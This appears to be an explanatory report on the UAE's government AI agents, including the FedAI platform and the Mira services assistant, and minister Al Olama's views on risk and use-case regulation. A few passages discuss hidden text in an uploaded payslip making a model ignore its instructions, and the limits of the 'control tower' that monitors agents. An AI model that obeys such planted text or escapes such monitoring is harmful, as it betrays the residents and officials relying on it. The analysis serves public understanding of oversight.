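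In November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared federal platform, FedAI. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists its targets, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and keeping at least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure. Two days later, on 27 November, the UAE government named the first 17 partners:

- **UAE companies and groups:** G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42, Etisalat, du, Moro Hub, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI and EDC.
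- **Foreign companies:** Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and Cohere.

Microsoft and IBM had also been at the 2023 Assembly. Through FedAI, federal entities are supposed to choose approved suppliers from one portal and share what they build. The platform will also host open models, which others can download and run, on the country's own infrastructure. The government presents this as an alternative to unregulated use of online tools, a problem the 2023 guide left to each ministry. If it works, employees will have an approved place to enter confidential emails.

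Sheikh Hamdan, who is also a federal deputy prime minister, said on the same day that the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work. That suggests much of the government was still testing. Progress on the training programme is less clear. In September, the UAE government listed the training of 80,000 employees among its existing efforts, but in November it was a target again. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports new partnerships to support the training.

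### Mira and the passport

Most residents will encounter the programme through Mira, a personal assistant for government services that Sheikh Mohammed unveiled on 23 November 2026. According to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, it is due to start in March 2027 with services such as residency, identity documents, passport renewal, education and healthcare. People will be able to write to it in their own language without knowing which authority handles their request. The UAE government says Mira will then carry out the service, using documents that public bodies already hold.

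Passport renewal shows how that differs from a chatbot. Suppose an Emirati woman writes that her passport is about to expire and she is travelling in two months. A chatbot lists the documents she needs, tells her the fee and gives her a link. She still has to find the form, fill it in, pay and track the application. If the chatbot gets the fee wrong, she will probably notice on the payment page.

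An agent also runs on a language model, but the developers connect the model to tools, which are small programs with fixed jobs, such as fetching a passport record, filling in an application or taking a payment. The model receives the woman's message and a list of the tools, then outputs the name of one tool and the details it needs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The agent might fetch her record, find that her photograph is too old, ask her for a new one, then fill in the form and submit it. The process repeats until the application is submitted or a rule sends the case to an official.

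Mistakes in this process are more serious. If an agent fetches her sister's record, it may submit a valid application for the wrong person, with no odd wording to reveal the error. A well-designed service would show her the completed form and wait for her approval before paying or submitting. It would also restrict the agent to certain records and log each step, which Al Olama says the federal government already does for its agents. Bin Bishr (2026) argues in *Mira is a milestone* that people must keep control of the agents that act for them, and a confirmation button is the simplest form of that control.

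Mohammed bin Taliah, who leads the services track, has an ambitious timetable. He wants every UAE government service available through Mira by the end of 2027. This may be less demanding than giving half of them to agents by April 2028, because a service could be available through Mira even if Mira only takes the application in conversation and passes it to the same official who handles it today.

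On 25 November the UAE government announced that the Cabinet had approved Mira as the only platform for its services. Sheikh Mohammed also ordered a task force to speed up the work, according to TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed directs task force to 'accelerate work' on AI assistant*. A single platform would spare people the search for the right website, but a fault in Mira could delay passports, residency permits and identity cards at the same time. The old channels would be worth keeping open until Mira has worked for a while.

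## What risks does Al Olama see, and how does he want governments to handle them?

Al Olama has warned about job losses, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and a possible "big catastrophe", but also against regulating AI too heavily. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and he wants countries to agree quickly on limits for the most dangerous uses. He has expressed these views mostly at conferences, and they aren't always consistent.

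### What he said from May 2023 to July 2026

A few weeks after his office published the 2023 guide, Al Olama called for a global coalition to regulate AI. He said that if a country enriches uranium to weapons grade, the world finds out even if that country does not disclose it, and he wanted "the same level of oversight on AI", according to The National. He thought national rules could not be enough, because AI that went wrong in China, the US or Britain would harm people in the UAE however good the country's own safeguards were. He also said governments could not wait for executives such as OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to work out a plan with lawmakers.

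*UAE to play 'central role' in AI but needs greater regulation* (Gibbon, 2023) reported that Altman visited Abu Dhabi that June and discussed the government's use of AI with the finance minister. Habib Al Mulla, an Emirati lawyer, used the occasion to call for more regulation, although his own firm was already using ChatGPT. Al Olama's public conversation with Altman took place in February 2024.

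On 11 October 2023 Al Olama told the Assembly that waiting 20 years to govern AI would be too late. In the same talk he said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." Cabral's *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* explains that he said this because AI is not one tool, and a self-driving car needs different rules from a language model. The Dubai Future Foundation's calmer account of the talk omits the warning of catastrophe but includes his description of the global discussion on AI governance as a "non-starter" and his alternative, "we can govern the use cases."

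Kathy Gibson reports that at Gitex, a technology fair in Dubai, probably the same month, he listed climate change, pandemics and "bad AI" as humanity's three big challenges but was most worried about biotechnology. He feared that someone would create an invisible threat that spread before anyone noticed, and he thought AI could help them do it.

By late November he was warning about the opposite danger, overregulation. At a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi, he compared heavy regulation of AI to an Ottoman ban on printing (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). In a Fortune interview, *Insight from the UAE's minister for A.I* (2023), he placed himself at five on a scale from one (most pessimistic) to ten. He said people should worry about any official at six or above, or at four or below.

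Al Olama spoke with Altman by video at the World Governments Summit on 13 February 2024. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024) reports Altman's suggestion that the country become a contained setting where people try out new technology before governments settle the rules. Al Olama asked him which single regulatory decision he would make as the UAE's AI minister for a day. According to the consultancy Cenerva, Altman first proposed more sandboxes, then changed his answer to a global system like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Any such body would have to oversee Altman's own company. The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024) says both men had recommended one before. Altman also said he would hold a global AI summit in the UAE, and Al Olama replied "consider it done", according to *Dubai* (Abdulla, 2024).

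In October 2024, Al Olama again urged governments to act quickly. He said social media was already a problem in 2007 or 2008, but governments were only now discussing solutions. *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (Alomar, 2024) reports that he wanted AI rules to come before the damage this time. Later that month, the Cabinet approved an official position on international AI policy that his office had helped write, according to *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

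In July 2026, Al Olama told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that AI could become "tyrannical" if a few companies or countries controlled it. *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) reports that he put access to technology and infrastructure first. He also asked for independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI across borders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. He called his outlook "cautiously optimistic".

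### The risks by kind

| Kind of risk | His examples | What he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Deepfakes; AI that helps someone create a biological threat | Strict rules where the technology does harm |
| Misinformation | False news and images | Wider use of detection tools; a sceptical public |
| Job loss | Workers whose tasks AI takes over | "Reskill, retool, and retire" |
| Falling behind | Countries that overregulate, or that lack access to AI | Trained officials; access for "the many" |
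| Catastrophe | Autonomous weapons; artificial general intelligence, which some believe will make people obsolete | Agreement between countries |

Al Olama's plan for job losses is his most developed. Some workers would train for a different role, others would get AI tools for the job they have, and those too old to retrain could retire early. This suits a country where the government employs most working citizens and can offer them a pension. But foreigners make up most of the UAE's workforce, and their right to live there usually depends on having a job, so early retirement would do little for them.

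Al Olama says much less about how a government might use AI against its own residents. An Associated Press report on his conversation with Altman, carried by Scripps News, noted that speech in the UAE remains tightly controlled and that the Abu Dhabi company G42 had faced spying allegations over its ties to a phone app identified as spyware. He and Altman discussed neither issue. The omission matters more now that G42 is one of the government's partners for AI agents. In his Geneva speech, "tyrannical" AI referred to economic and technological power, not state surveillance.

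He also passed over more ordinary risks. When Fortune's interviewer asked him about bias, data protection, intellectual property and hallucination, he answered with the need for balance and global dialogue. Earlier in the interview he had called the UAE's data the least biased because people of 200 nationalities live there. That doesn't follow, because a set of loan decisions can be unfair to some groups however many nationalities appear in it.

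### AI inside the government

When Al Olama talks about the government's own AI, he keeps returning to the danger of ignorance. He told Fortune that his job was to oversee AI across departments so that each could learn from the others and not start "from zero". He said that more than 400 officials at director level and above had by then taken an eight-month course with the University of Oxford and were becoming advisers to ministers. The figure is his own, and attendance does not prove that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

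He applied the same idea to defence, saying in remarks reported by The National that if the people who deploy a system don't understand what it can do, unexpected events will always hurt people. At Davos in 2024 he complained that some of those involved in regulating AI were approaching it "with ignorance", according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. At Gitex he said that bureaucrats too often restrict what they don't understand. So he expects training to prevent both careless use and needless bans.

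Al Olama also told Fortune that governments should have an AI minister because AI in one field can affect another, so someone needs a view of the whole. This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with his wish to regulate AI one use at a time.

### The case for regulating uses

Use-case regulation means setting rules for particular applications of AI and not for the underlying technology or models. Al Olama has given the argument for it only in pieces. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

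1. AI is a name for many tools that work and fail in different ways.
2. The harm from a failure depends largely on where people use the tool. An invented sentence does no damage in a birthday poem but could do a lot in a medical record.
3. A single set of rules would therefore be too strict for the poem or too lax for the medical record.
4. Authorities that already oversee transport, health or banking know what harm looks like in their own field, so they are the right ones to regulate AI there.

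The first step is almost word for word Al Olama's. The other steps are the most natural way to connect it to his conclusion that governments should regulate AI through the sectors that use it.

A rule about "language models" could hardly distinguish between different uses of the same model. For example, a ministry might use one model to answer questions from applicants for income support, copy figures from their payslips into a form, and recommend whether to grant the money. For the questions, a regulator might require only a link to the official rules and a way to reach a person. For the payslips, it could have staff check a sample of forms against the originals. For the recommendation, it could forbid any refusal that an official hasn't reviewed and signed, and give the family written reasons and a right of appeal.

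### Harm outside any approved use

A fraudster could use the same model without asking for approval, either to forge payslips or to write to thousands of applicants in the ministry's name and ask for their bank details. Fraud is already a crime, but prosecution comes after the money is gone and doesn't change the model.

Flaws in the model are a separate problem. Suppose text hidden in an uploaded payslip could make the model ignore the ministry's instructions. Every other ministry using the model might have the same weakness, and each would have to find it on its own. The company that trained the model could test for it once for all of them.

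Use-case regulation is hardest to apply to the scenario Al Olama himself fears most, in which someone asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen. That person is not working in any sector whose regulator has approved the use.

This is one reason the European Union's AI Act puts duties on model providers as well. Much of the Act regulates how AI is used, with strict requirements for high-risk uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. But companies that provide general-purpose models must also document them and inform the developers who build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU is trying to do something Al Olama called impossible, and he may doubt that it will work.

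His best reply is probably that the UAE cannot easily make an American company retrain a model, but it can refuse to buy one. A government that asks for safety tests before it approves a model gets some of the benefit of a law regulating providers. Regulators can also intervene where misuse becomes physical, for instance by having firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, whichever chatbot the customer used. For the few models that need oversight before anyone uses them, he could point to the international body he has supported.

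That division of labour seems reasonable, but it still requires somebody to govern the models, which is the main point. The UAE also develops models as well as buying them. At Gitex, Al Olama was proud that UAE-based companies had launched several large language models, and federal law could put duties on those companies now.

### Fast agreement on a "non-starter"

In the talk where he dismissed the global discussion, Al Olama also urged countries to reach consensus on AI faster than they had on climate change, according to the Dubai Future Foundation. These positions are compatible if he objected to the subject of the discussion rather than to having one. For example, countries could agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear missiles without agreeing on how to regulate AI in general.

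The uranium comparison is harder to reconcile with use-case regulation. Inspectors monitor enrichment because weapons-grade material is dangerous whatever its owner plans to do with it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to monitor the computing power that companies use to train very capable models, which would regulate the technology itself rather than its uses. Al Olama may have changed his mind between May and October 2023, but he never said so, and The Circuit still listed him as a supporter of a nuclear-style agency in February 2024.

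### The sultan and the printing press

In Al Olama's account, the Middle East led the world until it banned the printing press for "189 years". Calligraphers asked the sultan to protect their jobs, religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and advisers wanted to see how the press affected other societies first. He compares these concerns to today's fears about AI: job loss, misinformation and the unknown. Hetzner identifies the sultan as Selim I and dates the decision to 1515.

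Historians are much less certain that there was a ban. In "Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?" (2017), Kathryn Schwartz examined the claim that Bayezid II and then Selim I outlawed printing. Nobody has produced the text of either decree, and the story comes largely from later European writers. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed, so a general ban on printing presses is hard to believe.

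Ottoman Muslims did take up printing late. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened his press for Turkish books in Arabic script after Sultan Ahmed III gave permission in 1727. That is 212 years after 1515, not 189. Historians have offered several explanations for the delay that don't depend on a ban. Copyists already met much of the demand for books, many readers valued manuscripts, and printers needed a large and expensive set of type because Arabic letters join and change shape.

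If those explanations are right, a society can fall behind without banning anything, because too few people want a new technology or can profit from it. The remedy would then be skills and investment more than light regulation, and Al Olama's training courses fit that remedy fairly well. He needs a better example for his warning that a bad ban can do lasting damage, though the warning itself is still reasonable.

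His social media example also supports the opposite conclusion, because he thinks governments spent too long waiting to see what would happen. A minister who knew both examples would still have to work out which one each use of AI resembles.

### The control tower

At a panel discussion in Dubai in October 2026, Al Olama described a "control tower" for the AI agents in federal services. The newspaper Emarat Al Youm reports that the tower records what the agents do and how they make decisions, and that employees and other AI systems continually audit those records. The tower is meant to supervise the agents' performance and reduce the risk that they stray from their assigned course. According to Sky News Arabia, this was the first time the UAE had revealed the tower.

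In the income-support example, the log might show that an agent refused a family because the agent had fetched last year's payslip. An auditing system could flag an unusual number of refusals that week, and an employee could reopen the cases. The record of actions is more dependable than the record of decisions, because ordinary software can log each use of a tool, while a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. An auditing system built on the same model as the agent might also fail to notice the agent's mistakes.

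In the same session, he called for rules to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch weapons, including missiles and warheads. He warned that without international agreement, accidents could destroy trust in AI. He wanted countries to move from discussion to clear commitments with deadlines.

A ban of this kind is the simplest form of use-case regulation, since it forbids a use without restricting the model itself. It is also firmer than his position in 2023, when he told the Assembly that AI-powered drones could work well in military operations but would be "a big issue" if they went wrong. The ban would be difficult to enforce because a drone that waits for human permission and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, whereas enriching uranium takes equipment that inspectors can look for.

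Most of the dangers Al Olama named in October 2026 were already in his 2023 speeches. He had earlier called for dialogue and a coalition, but his proposals were now more specific and included a ban on one use of AI, deadlines and a monitoring system. The UAE government had also gone from advising staff about chatbots to running AI agents that need supervision.

No audit results from the tower seem to be public. It is unclear from the basic description how many decisions a human reviews, who can stop an agent, and whether the auditors are independent of the ministries they check. The tower is a federal system, so it may not cover agents that Dubai's departments run. It is also unclear whether a family refused income support could see the log of its case.
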